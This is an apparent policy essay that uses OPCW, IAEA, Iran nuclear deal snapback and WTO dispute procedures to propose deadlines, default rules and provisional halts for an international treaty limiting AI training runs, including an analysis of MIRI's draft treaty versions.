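A finding needs 28 votes in the Council. No single member can veto it, but any 14 can block it by withholding their votes. The nine Asian and five Eastern European members would be enough, as would the ten Western members and four others. Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, so a group far too small to keep inspectors out can still prevent a finding. Not voting helps the requesting state when the Council decides whether to block an inspection, but it helps the accused state when the Council decides on a finding.

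The accused state may be able to vote on its own case because paragraph 24, unlike the rule on blocking an inspection, does not exclude the two states in dispute from the decision. An AI treaty should let both states speak but not vote, and count the majority among the remaining members.

The lack of a veto has limited Russia's ability to obstruct the OPCW. *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), a memo from FDD, a Washington advocacy institute that favours tougher measures against Moscow, describes how Russia and a small coalition began to prevent decisions by consensus in 2018. They delayed major decisions but could not block them, because Western governments kept winning two-thirds majorities.

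Beyond the Council's own power to ask a state to correct the problem, Article XII gives the Conference three measures:

- It can restrict or suspend the state's rights under the Convention, on the Council's recommendation, if the state fails to do what the Council asked in time.
- It can recommend collective measures to members if the breach may seriously damage the Convention's purpose.
- It must take particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Five countries do have a veto in the Security Council.

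The Conference cannot expel a member. Even suspension comes only after the Council makes a request, the state misses the time limit, the Council recommends action, and the Conference votes.

### Forty-eight hours to decide on help

Article X of the Convention does set a deadline for the Council to decide on a request for assistance. A state can make this request if it believes that someone has used chemical weapons against it, or riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare. It can also do so if another state's prohibited activities threaten it.

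The Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours of receiving the request and complete it within 72 hours. He or she can extend it by up to 72 hours at a time, with a report at the end of each extension. The Council must meet within 24 hours of receiving an investigation report and decide within the next 24 hours whether to send additional assistance. Without an extension, the decision should come within six days of the request. The decision needs only a simple majority, which is 21 votes if the Council counts all its members, as it does for procedural decisions. If there is sufficient proof of victims and help cannot wait, the Director-General can send emergency assistance without a vote.

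The treaty text does not explain why governments accepted a deadline here but not for a finding. The most likely reason is that the Council can vote to help a state without deciding who attacked it. The assistance consists of things like detectors, protective clothing and antidotes, so a mistake wastes some equipment. The state asking for help also wants the investigators to come, so they are less likely to lose days arguing over access. A finding, by contrast, names a state that will probably dispute the evidence and may retaliate against governments that voted for it.

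Drafters of an AI treaty could separate the two questions in the same way. Within 48 hours of the inspectors' preliminary report, the council could decide by simple majority whether a suspected training run should stay halted and whether the operator must keep preserving its records. Members could vote for these measures without accusing anyone. This would not speed up the finding, but it would reduce the harm caused by the delay.

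### Syria, from the attacks to the suspension

There is no challenge inspection to study, so the best available test of this stage is Ltamenah, a Syrian town hit by three chemical attacks in late March 2017. On 8 April 2020, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried them out. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, a 2026 commentary published by the Syrian Network for Human Rights, that the air force used sarin, a nerve agent, in two attacks and chlorine in a third, which hit the town's hospital. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, noted that the Technical Secretariat had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

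| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing who was responsible | Late March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | About 1,100 |
| Council's decision | 8 April 2020 | 9 July 2020 | 92 |
| Syria's time to comply | 9 July 2020 | 7 October 2020 | 90 |
| Conference's decision to suspend rights | 7 October 2020 | 21 April 2021 | 196 |

The Council adopted its decision, which France had proposed, by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against. The 29 votes were one more than the Council needed, though Britain's ambassador called the result a "resounding majority", according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

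The Council accepted that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria had used chemical weapons. Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*, called the decision the OPCW's most formal finding of a violation since the Convention entered into force. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything connected to the three attacks and any other chemical weapons it still had, and to correct the declaration it had made on joining in 2013.

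The Council also gave the Director-General 100 days to report whether Syria had complied, according to OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020). The report came out on 14 October, three days early. Syria had completed none of the three measures.

Six months later, the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in OPCW bodies. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arab newspaper, reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Abstentions normally don't count in a Conference vote, so the motion passed with 85%, above the required two thirds. Under the Council's rule, which counts all members, the motion would have needed 129 of 193 votes and fallen 42 short. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by the Convention.

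### Where the time went

About 1,200 days passed between the attacks and the Council's finding. The Council took 92 of those days, roughly 8%, and establishing responsibility took the rest.

But the investigators worked for only part of those 1,100 days. Abdulghany notes that the mandate of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, an earlier body that assigned blame for chemical attacks in Syria, ended in November 2017. The Conference did not decide to replace it until June 2018, so for about seven months the OPCW had no team responsible for naming the attacker. Another 21 months passed before the new team issued its first report, and the Syrian government refused to cooperate with the team. An AI treaty could avoid the first of these delays by giving its inspectors authority from the start to identify who operated a data centre and who ordered a training run.

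The Council spent part of its 92 days waiting for a meeting. It usually holds regular sessions in March, July and October, and it took up the April report at its next session, which opened on 7 July. It can meet between sessions when needed, so a deadline could have brought the discussion forward by weeks.

But an earlier vote might have failed. The decision passed with one vote to spare, so its supporters may have needed the time to persuade hesitant governments, and some members would have wanted their own experts to read the report first. A one-week deadline could have given Russia a victory by forcing the vote before 28 governments were ready to vote yes.

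The Conference's part in the delay was partly due to the pandemic, which, FDD explains, split the 2020 session in two, with one part in November and December and the other the following April. The Convention already offers a faster route, since a special session requested by the Council must open within 30 days unless the request specifies another date. If the Council had requested one right after the Director-General's report of 14 October, the Conference could in principle have met by the middle of November.

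### What investigators found after Assad

The Assad government fell in December 2024. The following October, the OPCW Council decision *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the old regime. The Secretariat had reported gaps in Syria's declaration throughout that time. AP (2026) reports that Syria had declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, while the OPCW had reason to believe there were another 100 sites.

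The new government opened sites that the old one had kept closed. From March 2025, OPCW teams visited declared and suspected locations, took samples and interviewed former weapons experts. In May 2026, the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration on 15 June. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The newspaper's Arabic edition reported that Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

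These discoveries support the Council's view in 2020 that Syria was still hiding chemical weapons. They also show that a deadline can do little against a determined government. Assad's officials would have had strong reason to hide the documents however long the OPCW gave its inspectors. Similarly, if a government refused to hand over its computing logs in an AI case, inspectors could report the refusal on time but would be no closer to knowing how the chips had been used.

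The Conference had suspended Syria's rights until the Director-General reported that it had completed all the measures the Council demanded in 2020. Syria never met this condition. In February 2026, OPCW (2026) still described the declaration as neither accurate nor complete, and Abdulghany reports that 19 of 26 issues remained open on 29 June. But OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) had already allowed the Council to restore Syria's rights without this condition being met, "taking into account any progress made". The Conference specified that this decision set no precedent.

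The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, exactly six years after its finding. DW reported that 67 states sponsored the decision. This was reasonable because the government that used the gas was gone and its successor was cooperating. But it also shows that governments can waive a condition they set themselves, and they could also waive a deadline that appeared only in a council decision.

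### Breaches that the OPCW did not name

The missed deadline of 2012 is harder to reconcile with the view that clear facts lead to a quick finding. The Convention gave states ten years from its entry into force to destroy their chemical weapons, which meant 29 April 2007 for the original members. The Conference could extend this by up to five years. Russia and the United States both received extensions to 29 April 2012, and both were going to miss that date too.

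Nobody had to investigate whether the destruction of chemical weapons was behind schedule. Russia had declared about 40,000 tons and destroyed 60% of it by the end of 2011. The United States had declared about 28,000 tons and destroyed 90%, and it openly said that it would not finish in time. Libya was also late. A heating unit broke down there in February 2011, and civil war and UN sanctions then delayed the work.

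*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) reports that the Council did not consider the penalties in Article XII a viable option. On 1 December 2011, five months before the deadline, the Conference instead adopted a special arrangement under its general power to decide any matter within the Convention's scope. The three states were to finish as soon as they could, submit plans with their own completion dates, and accept regular reviews of their progress.

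The decision did not call any of them non-compliant. Iran objected, calling the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance", and wanted a strict time limit and a report to the United Nations. Iran had its own reasons to embarrass Washington, but it was right that the delay was non-compliance under the plain words of the treaty.

The article's subtitle calls the arrangement an "informal noncompliance procedure". Malgosia Fitzmaurice, a legal scholar it quotes, says such procedures mainly aim to bring a state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. That approach probably suited the case, because both large possessors were spending heavily on destruction and had no obvious wish to keep the weapons. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, eleven years late.

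Albania had an even easier time. Its deadline was also 29 April 2007, and it told the Council two days beforehand that it would not finish, but never applied for an extension. A burned-out incinerator reportedly caused the delay, and Albania completed the work that July.

The accusations against Russia over Ukraine show a different kind of avoidance. In November 2026, the United Kingdom told the Conference that Russian forces were violating the Convention by using riot control agents on the battlefield. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* records that Britain relied on a Ukrainian national investigation whose methodology the Secretariat had endorsed. Britain then asked other members to support an independent OPCW effort to identify those responsible.

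FDD argued in 2024 that the OPCW should treat Russia as it had treated Syria, giving it 90 days to comply and suspending it if it did not. FDD thought that Washington and its allies were holding back because they feared losing votes on a measure aimed at Moscow. A late 2023 vote on Syria suggests why they might, since the Conference recommended restrictions on chemical exports to the country by 69 votes to 10, but 45 states abstained. If the Council had split in the same proportions, about 23 of its 41 members would have voted in favour, five short of the 28 needed for a decision. Getting 28 votes against Russia would presumably be harder than getting them against Syria.

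An AI treaty would have the same problem with its most powerful members. Suppose the United States or China admitted that one of its companies had trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP without authorisation, and promised to delete it. Other governments would be tempted to accept the promise and avoid calling the run a breach. The treaty could let them choose a mild response, but it should require the council to record separately whether the run broke the limit. Otherwise, the next state to exceed the limit will ask for the same treatment and point out that nobody called the first case a violation.

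### Two speeds at the nuclear agency

The speed of a finding can vary greatly under the same rules at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its 35-member Board of Governors has no deadline for a finding either. In June 2003, the agency's Director General reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005, more than two years later. Britain, France and Germany spent much of that time negotiating with Iran and preferred to hold the finding back as a threat.

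In 2025, the Board made its finding on 12 June, 12 days after the Director General circulated a critical report. The governments behind the finding had prepared well. The Board had asked for the report the previous November, and it came out shortly before a scheduled meeting.

The agency's voting rule also helped, because the Board needs only a majority of the members voting. It found against Iran by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions in 2005, and by 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions in 2025. Both findings would have failed under the OPCW's rule of two thirds of all members, which would have required 24 votes.

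### Which delays a deadline could reach

| Cause of delay | Example | What a deadline could do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next meeting | Council and Conference on Syria, 2020–2021 | Remove most of the wait |
| Time for the accused state to comply | Syria's 90 days | Shorten it |
| No body authorised to assign blame | Syria, November 2017 to June 2018 | Nothing, unless the treaty creates the body |
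| Obstruction of investigators | Syria's undeclared sites | Very little |
| Too few votes | Accusations against Russia | Force a vote, which may fail |
| Reluctance to name a breach | Missed destruction deadline, 2012 | Little, unless members must vote yes or no |

The wait between meetings is the easiest delay to reduce. If the Council had been required to decide on the Ltamenah report within 14 days, and the same 29 members had voted in favor, the finding would have come 78 days sooner. That would have shortened the time between the attacks and the finding by less than 7%.

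The same deadline would matter much more after a fast inspection. If a challenge inspection produced its final report 39 days after notice and the council then took 92 days to decide, as it did over Syria, the council's deliberations would take up 70% of the time from notice to finding. A 14-day limit would bring the finding forward from day 131 to day 53, assuming the inspectors had found enough evidence and enough council members would vote for the finding.

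Compliance deadlines could also be much shorter for AI. Syria had to account for years of weapons production, whereas an operator can halt a training run within an hour. A council could reasonably give a state 24 hours to stop the run and ten days to hand over the records and model files.

An AI treaty should therefore require its council to meet within a week of the final report and to vote within two weeks on whether the state carried out a prohibited training run. It should allow one short extension, by simple majority, for governments still studying the evidence. It should also state that a failed vote leaves the question open, because an accused state would claim that the council had cleared it even if 27 of 41 members had voted against it.

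## Treaties that attach a result to a missed deadline

A council that must vote within two weeks may still adjourn or fall short of a majority. For the deadline to change the outcome, the treaty also needs a default rule that sets the result if the council doesn't decide in time. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule for inspections but not for findings.

The table shows what happens under three procedures outside the Convention when the responsible body does not decide. Two come from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and one from the World Trade Organization (WTO).

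| Procedure | Time limit | If the body does not decide | Votes needed to get a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a suspect site in Iran | 24 days | The deal does not say | 5 of 8 |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | 30 days | Sanctions return | 9 of 15, with no veto |
| Adoption of a WTO panel's report | 60 days, unless someone appeals | The report takes effect | Every member present |

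### Twenty-four days to enter a site in Iran

The 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its eight participants were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The text, attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), includes a procedure for giving IAEA inspectors access to sites Iran has not declared.

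The IAEA begins by giving Iran the basis for its concern and asking for an explanation. This stage has no deadline. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the agency can request access in writing, which starts the 24 days:

- Iran and the IAEA have 14 days to agree on access or on another way to settle the concern.
- If they fail, the deal's Joint Commission, in which each participant has one vote, has seven days to consult with Iran and, if there is still no agreement, to advise what Iran must do.
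- Iran then has three days to do it.

The Commission decides by consensus or with five votes in favour. The EEAS's *Annex IV*, the EU diplomatic service's copy of the rules, requires it to meet within three days of a request about access. Meetings need no quorum, so members cannot stop one by staying away, but an absence makes five votes harder to reach.

The deal does not say what happens if there are fewer than five votes. In 2015 this hardly seemed to matter. *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, pointed out that the United States and the Europeans held five of the eight votes. But the United States' withdrawal in 2018 left the Europeans with four votes, and the text still required five. From then on, an order against Iran's wishes would have needed Russia's or China's vote.

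The same deal did set default outcomes for proposed sales of nuclear equipment to Iran. A working group had 30 working days to consider a sale, and recommended approval if no member had objected by then. The Security Council then had five working days to reject the recommendation. If it didn't, the sale was approved.

The IAEA does not appear to have taken any dispute through the full 24 days, so nobody knows whether the limits would have held. A state could easily have delayed at the explanation stage instead. It could also have used the deal's general dispute procedure, which allowed up to 35 days before a complaint went to the Security Council. The Council then had another 30 days. If the 24-, 35- and 30-day periods had run in full, one after another, the process would have taken 89 days.

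A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation could complete about eight prohibited training runs in 24 days, so an AI treaty that copied the 24-day limit would also need to require a halt to training.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can normally veto new sanctions. According to Just Security, a legal website, the powers negotiating with Iran worried that one of the five would protect Iran if it broke the deal. Their solution, known as "snapback", was to make the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief instead.

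Under Resolution 2231, a state in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council that it believed another participant was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to. If the Council had not adopted one by the end of the thirtieth day, Greenwich Mean Time, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end the relief but not to stop the sanctions from returning.

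The old resolutions already listed the sanctions, so the Council did not have to draft anything. The three European governments that used the procedure in 2025 needed only to state their belief that Iran had broken the deal, without a finding by the Council. They did so in the letter published in Iran Watch's *E3 Foreign Ministers' Notification* (2025).

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent that letter on 28 August 2025. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). If they had waited another month, the 30 days would have ended after it expired.

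On 19 September, four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The 30 days ran out on 27 September, and the UN treats the sanctions as having returned that day.

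The deadline took effect, but Russia, China and Iran did not accept the result. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes Russia's representative as saying, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) lists three objections: the Europeans had not tried in good faith to settle the dispute, had not followed the procedure, and could not enforce a deal they had broken.

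Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification. This reading fits the resolution's wording better. But the attached deal says that a notification should describe the state's good-faith efforts to use the earlier dispute procedure, so the first two objections have some basis in the text.

A similar argument had stopped snapback in August 2020. The United States tried to use it two years after leaving the deal, arguing in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution gave it a fixed right to snapback. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), and the Council's president, Indonesia, said it could take no further action without consensus.

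The 30-day clock was therefore not fully automatic, because someone had to accept that it had started. An AI treaty should state exactly who can start each clock and let the secretariat certify the start with a dated notice. The secretariat would check only that an authorized state or official had sent the required document, not whether the accusation was true.

### A year of obstruction

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, so they obstructed their enforcement. The Council's members could not agree on a chair for the committee that oversees the sanctions. In March 2026, Russia and China objected to holding a meeting about the sanctions but lost the vote 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Pakistan's delegate complained that the dispute was also delaying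 appointments to the Council's other committees.

A panel of experts was also supposed to report violations of the sanctions. Russia and China rejected all eight candidates that the UN Secretariat proposed in April 2026, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). On 17 September, eleven Security Council members voted for a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it.

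Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but a government that wants to ignore them now has less to fear from UN monitoring. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions one possible remedy, a monitoring team of willing countries like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, though Russia and China would probably dismiss it as partisan.

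### Trade rulings that take effect almost automatically

The WTO comes closest to having an automatic finding. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of independent experts hears both sides and writes a report with its legal conclusions. Under the rules quoted by the Cato Institute (2019), the panel generally has six months, and no more than nine months may pass between its establishment and the circulation of its report.

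The report then goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, where every WTO member has a seat. Within 60 days, the body adopts the report unless a party appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it. Rejection would need the winning side's agreement, so adoption is almost certain. Before 1995, adoption needed a consensus in favour, so the losing side could block it. METI, Japan's trade ministry, calls the current rule the "negative consensus method" and notes that it also applies to setting up a panel and authorising retaliation.

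By the time this default applies, the panel has already decided, after months of argument, whether a country broke the rules. The other governments' silence only gives that decision legal force.

The weakness is the exception for appeals, since the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending. According to the online database *WTO Panel Reports*, a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco produced four reports in a single document, but the members adopted only two at that stage because parties appealed the other two.

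An appeal should normally take no more than 60 days, but it must be heard by three members of the Appellate Body, which is meant to have seven. Governments appoint members by ordinary consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, complaining that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, and by mid-December 2019 only one member was left.

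A losing government could then appeal to a body that could not hear the case, which kept the panel's report from taking effect. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case that the European Union had brought against its ban on nickel ore exports. The EU, China and others had set up a substitute appeal process among themselves in 2020, but it binds only the governments that join.

The WTO's founders protected the adoption of reports from obstruction but did not protect appointments, and the Security Council made the same omission with its sanctions committee. An AI treaty should therefore also have a default rule for appointments. For example, if the council has not filled a vacancy within 60 days, the secretariat's candidate could take the post until the council agrees on someone else.

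### Stopping a run without declaring a breach

The council would vote early on whether a suspected run should stay halted. The resulting order would be provisional, lasting only while the case continues, and the finding would come later. Snapback attaches an automatic consequence to a deadline without an automatic finding, and an AI treaty should do the same.

The argument for making the order automatic is that an operator can resume a lawful run if the council stops it by mistake, whereas inspectors may never recover the model if the council mistakenly lets a prohibited run finish.

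Suppose *p* is the probability that the run is prohibited, *H* the harm if a prohibited run finishes, and *L* the loss from halting a lawful one. Halting does less expected damage when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *H*). If the harm is 99 times the loss, any probability above 1% justifies a halt. Nobody can measure the harm that precisely, but the threshold is low whenever the harm is much greater than the loss.

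A finding needs a much higher probability because it can lead to penalties, damage a government's reputation for years, and give its rivals a reason to leave the treaty. Waiting for better evidence also does less harm once the run has stopped.

Silence is also poor evidence of guilt. An ambassador may fail to vote because her instructions have not arrived, or because the accused state buys a lot of her country's gas. Neither reason bears on whether the run passed 10^24 FLOP. Silence can still be the basis for a provisional order, because such an order makes no claim about what happened.

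In a council of two, where neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, no one could decide a case before the deadline. An automatic finding of violation would therefore convict every accused member. Automatic acquittal would be no better, because no accusation could ever succeed.

An AI treaty could set these rules:

- **Provisional order.** Once the inspectors have submitted their preliminary report, the council has 48 hours to lift the halt by a simple majority of the neutral members. Otherwise, the halt continues until two weeks after the final report, and ends then unless the council votes to extend it.
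- **Finding.** The council votes within those two weeks. If it misses the deadline or fails to reach a majority either way, the case goes to a standing panel of independent judges with 60 days to rule. The ruling takes effect unless three quarters of the neutral members reject it.

Without an end date, a council might leave a run halted for years to avoid an embarrassing vote. If every earlier step took as long as the Convention's rules allow, the halt would end on day 53 after notice. The judges would rule by day 113, so a deadlocked case would still take almost four months, but states friendly to the accused could no longer prevent a finding by withholding their votes.

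The judges would need to be appointed before the first case, under the default rule for vacancies. The treaty should also either bar separate appeals or let the ruling take effect during an appeal.

### Haste, bad faith and refusal

Haste could lead the council to order a mistaken halt. It would have only 48 hours to consider a preliminary report, which might contain little more than a chip count and a list of missing records. China raised a similar concern before the snapback vote, warning that "hastily pushing for a vote" could worsen the confrontation. Some halts would be mistaken, and a 53-day halt would cost far more than a five-day one.

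The treaty can limit the damage by giving the operator a way to end a halt early. Snapback had such a provision, but only the state that had sent the notification could tell the Council that the issue was resolved. In September 2025, Russia said that Iran had made serious progress on the Europeans' three conditions, but France, one of the accusers, said that Iran had not met even a minimal demand, and its view prevailed. In an AI treaty, the secretariat should decide whether the issue is resolved, for example after confirming that the run was authorised or that its total computation was below the limit.

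A default in favour of a halt would make it easier for a government to disrupt a rival's training runs by making requests in bad faith. A quota on requests would help, but basing any lasting order on the inspectors' report would be a better protection. A state's stated belief was enough to start snapback. Under an AI treaty, once the inspectors have secured the evidence, the halt should continue by default only if they report unexplained computation, missing records or a refusal of access.

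This would not stop every abuse. A company may have innocent gaps in its logs, and a rival government with good intelligence might know about them. But the rival would have to persuade inspectors who work for neither government that the gaps were real.

**States may refuse to accept the rule.** This is the hardest objection. NIAC's *Memo* calls snapback a significant concession by Russia, China and Iran, but Russia and China gave up their veto only over sanctions on another country, and only for ten years. Resolution 2231 states that the deal should not set a precedent for any other state. An AI treaty would require the United States and China to accept automatic halts at their own companies' data centres, and each has since shown how it responds when a default rule produces a result it dislikes.

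Reciprocity might persuade them, because each government would gain a way to stop the other's prohibited runs without the other's consent. A rule that required both to vote in favour would not give them that. An expiry date could make the rule easier to accept, though the Europeans' rush in August 2025 suggests that states would try to force decisions on disputes shortly before the rule expired.

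If the two governments would accept only one of the two rules, drafters should keep the automatic halt and give up the judges' binding ruling. A finding might then never come, but without the halt a prohibited run could finish while the council was still arguing about whether to vote.

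## Draft AI agreements, and a suspected training run taken through three timetables

The 10^24 FLOP limit comes from one of two versions of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both versions borrow the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but drop its red-light rule, which lets an inspection start without anyone's approval.

### Two versions of one treaty

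*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is probably the earliest version. It is an undated page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Before the book came out, Aaron Scher of MIRI presented the treaty text in a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* and said that a coming paper might change the content. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) dates that paper, by Scher and colleagues, to November 2025. The paper also appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

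The website version would create an International Superintelligence Agency structured much like the OPCW, with a Conference of all members, a Technical Secretariat and a 15-seat Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, without a veto, and the other ten seats would go to members elected for two years.

The paper drops the Conference and reduces the Council to the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. Other countries could join the Council later, though MIRI describes the members as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two. Scher and colleagues argue that no AI agreement can work without both countries, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to consent. They also expect powerful states to join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. Giving both countries a veto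 would make the terms much easier for them to accept.

| | Convention | Website version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 15 | 2 at first |
| Votes on an inspection | 31 to block | 8 to approve | Both to approve |
| Time for that vote | 12 hours | No limit | No limit |
| Entry to an undeclared site | 120 hours from minimum notice | 24 hours from the call for an inspection | 24 hours from the call for an inspection |
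| Inspections a year in one country | No limit | 20 | 20 |
| Time on site | 84 hours | No limit | No limit |
| Final report | 30 days from the end of the inspection | No limit | No limit |
| Reply to another state's question | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Finding | 28 votes, no time limit | Majority, no time limit | Both, no time limit |

Both versions describe their numbers, including the 24 hours and the 20 inspections, as best guesses that need further study. Numbers like these can be hard to negotiate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

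Twenty a year is generous by that standard. But a country that has just had its twentieth inspection knows that no more will come that year unless the Council raises the limit, and the paper's rules let the United States or China block an increase.

### A right to ask for an inspection

Scher and colleagues cite the right to request an inspection under Article IX of the Convention as the model for their procedure. Under Article IX, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the Council blocks it. Under the MIRI draft, a request only puts the matter on the Council's agenda. The Council can then ask for more information, propose an inspection or do nothing, and it has no deadline.

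Under the paper's default rule, the Council does not adopt a proposal if its members cannot reach consensus. So if the United States suspects a data centre in China, its inspectors can go in only if China agrees, and vice versa. The notes to the draft call challenge inspections critical, because governments that see no credible threat of detection may fear that their rivals will cheat. The notes do not explain why the Council should have to approve each inspection.

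The consensus rule works better when the suspect is a third country. If the United States and China were both worried about a data centre elsewhere, they could approve an inspection within an hour, and the country concerned would have no vote. This fits the paper's idea of a coalition led by the two powers. But the most important cases are between the two, and Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

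The website version is less vulnerable, because one government cannot stop an inspection alone. But it still lets the accused state vote, and its quorum gives that state's allies an easy way to obstruct. A quorum is two thirds of the Council, or ten of its 15 members. If nine members want an inspection and the other six stay away, the meeting has no quorum and the inspection does not happen, even though nine is a majority. Under the Convention's three-quarters rule, blocking the inspection would take 12 votes, so six absences would guarantee that it went ahead.

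A second possible obstacle in both versions is that the suspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. The agency's staff would keep lists of approved inspectors, which avoids delay if the lists are ready before a case begins. But the draft has no rule for a government that approves nobody. A treaty could treat every inspector on the list as approved unless a government objected within 30 days of receiving the name.

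The draft does set deadlines and default rules for other decisions. In the website version, a country must report a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and the run counts as approved if 30 days pass without an answer, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. The Director-General can change a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Council members have 24 hours to reach consensus on such technical changes before they vote by simple majority.

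The paper replaces approval by silence with a requirement that inspectors representing both the United States and China approve declared runs above 10^22 FLOP in writing. Each government can therefore stop the other's declared training by refusing to sign. But inspections also need consent, so a government can protect its own hidden run by refusing to admit inspectors.

Under the paper, each Council member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff organisation that replaces the agency's Secretariat. This veto may cover orders to pause a training run or switch off hardware at the member's own data centres, since the draft makes no exception for them. A one-sentence exception for cases in which a Council member is the suspect would fix this, and it could also remove the suspect's vote on inspections.

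### Why the draft is in a hurry

Under both versions, a state asked about its compliance must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the drafters halved the Convention's 10-day limit because digital developments spread so quickly, and even five days may be too long. Five days probably would be too long, since 10,000 H100s could finish a prohibited training run in about 70 hours.

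Scher and colleagues also hope the procedure will be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging AI development with cyber operations, seizing chips, or destroying data centres by military force. A state may take these actions if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Normally it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, but it can skip these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

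This is a good reason to set deadlines. A government that knows it will get a ruling within days has some reason not to attack before then. But the draft sets no deadline for the ruling. The limits of 36 hours and five days apply only to the suspected state's reply. After that, the Council can commission documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend measures without any time limit. If the accused is the United States or China, the Council also needs that country's consent to find it in breach. A training run that takes 70 hours would easily count as a time-sensitive situation, so a worried government could attack without waiting for the Council.

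As a partial remedy, the paper would require its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, and both countries would also run their own verification. The United States could therefore satisfy itself within days that a Chinese site was not breaching the agreement, even if the Council never ruled. That might be enough to prevent an attack. The lack of a ruling is more dangerous when the evidence points to a breach, because other governments would have only the attacker's word that the attack was justified.

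In the website version, by contrast, the agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it determines that a run violates the treaty, in which case it must give every member enough information to judge. This rule is the closest either version comes to a finding by neutral staff, but it covers only runs that a country has declared, and it has no deadline either.

### Monitoring first, inspections second

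A state that dislikes making accusations might prefer a system in which machines report suspected violations. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposed one after a research sprint held in April 2026 by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They studied a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, 47% of the mechanisms relied on inspectors from an international organisation.

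From this they conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which they would model on the OPCW. Its work would have three parts:

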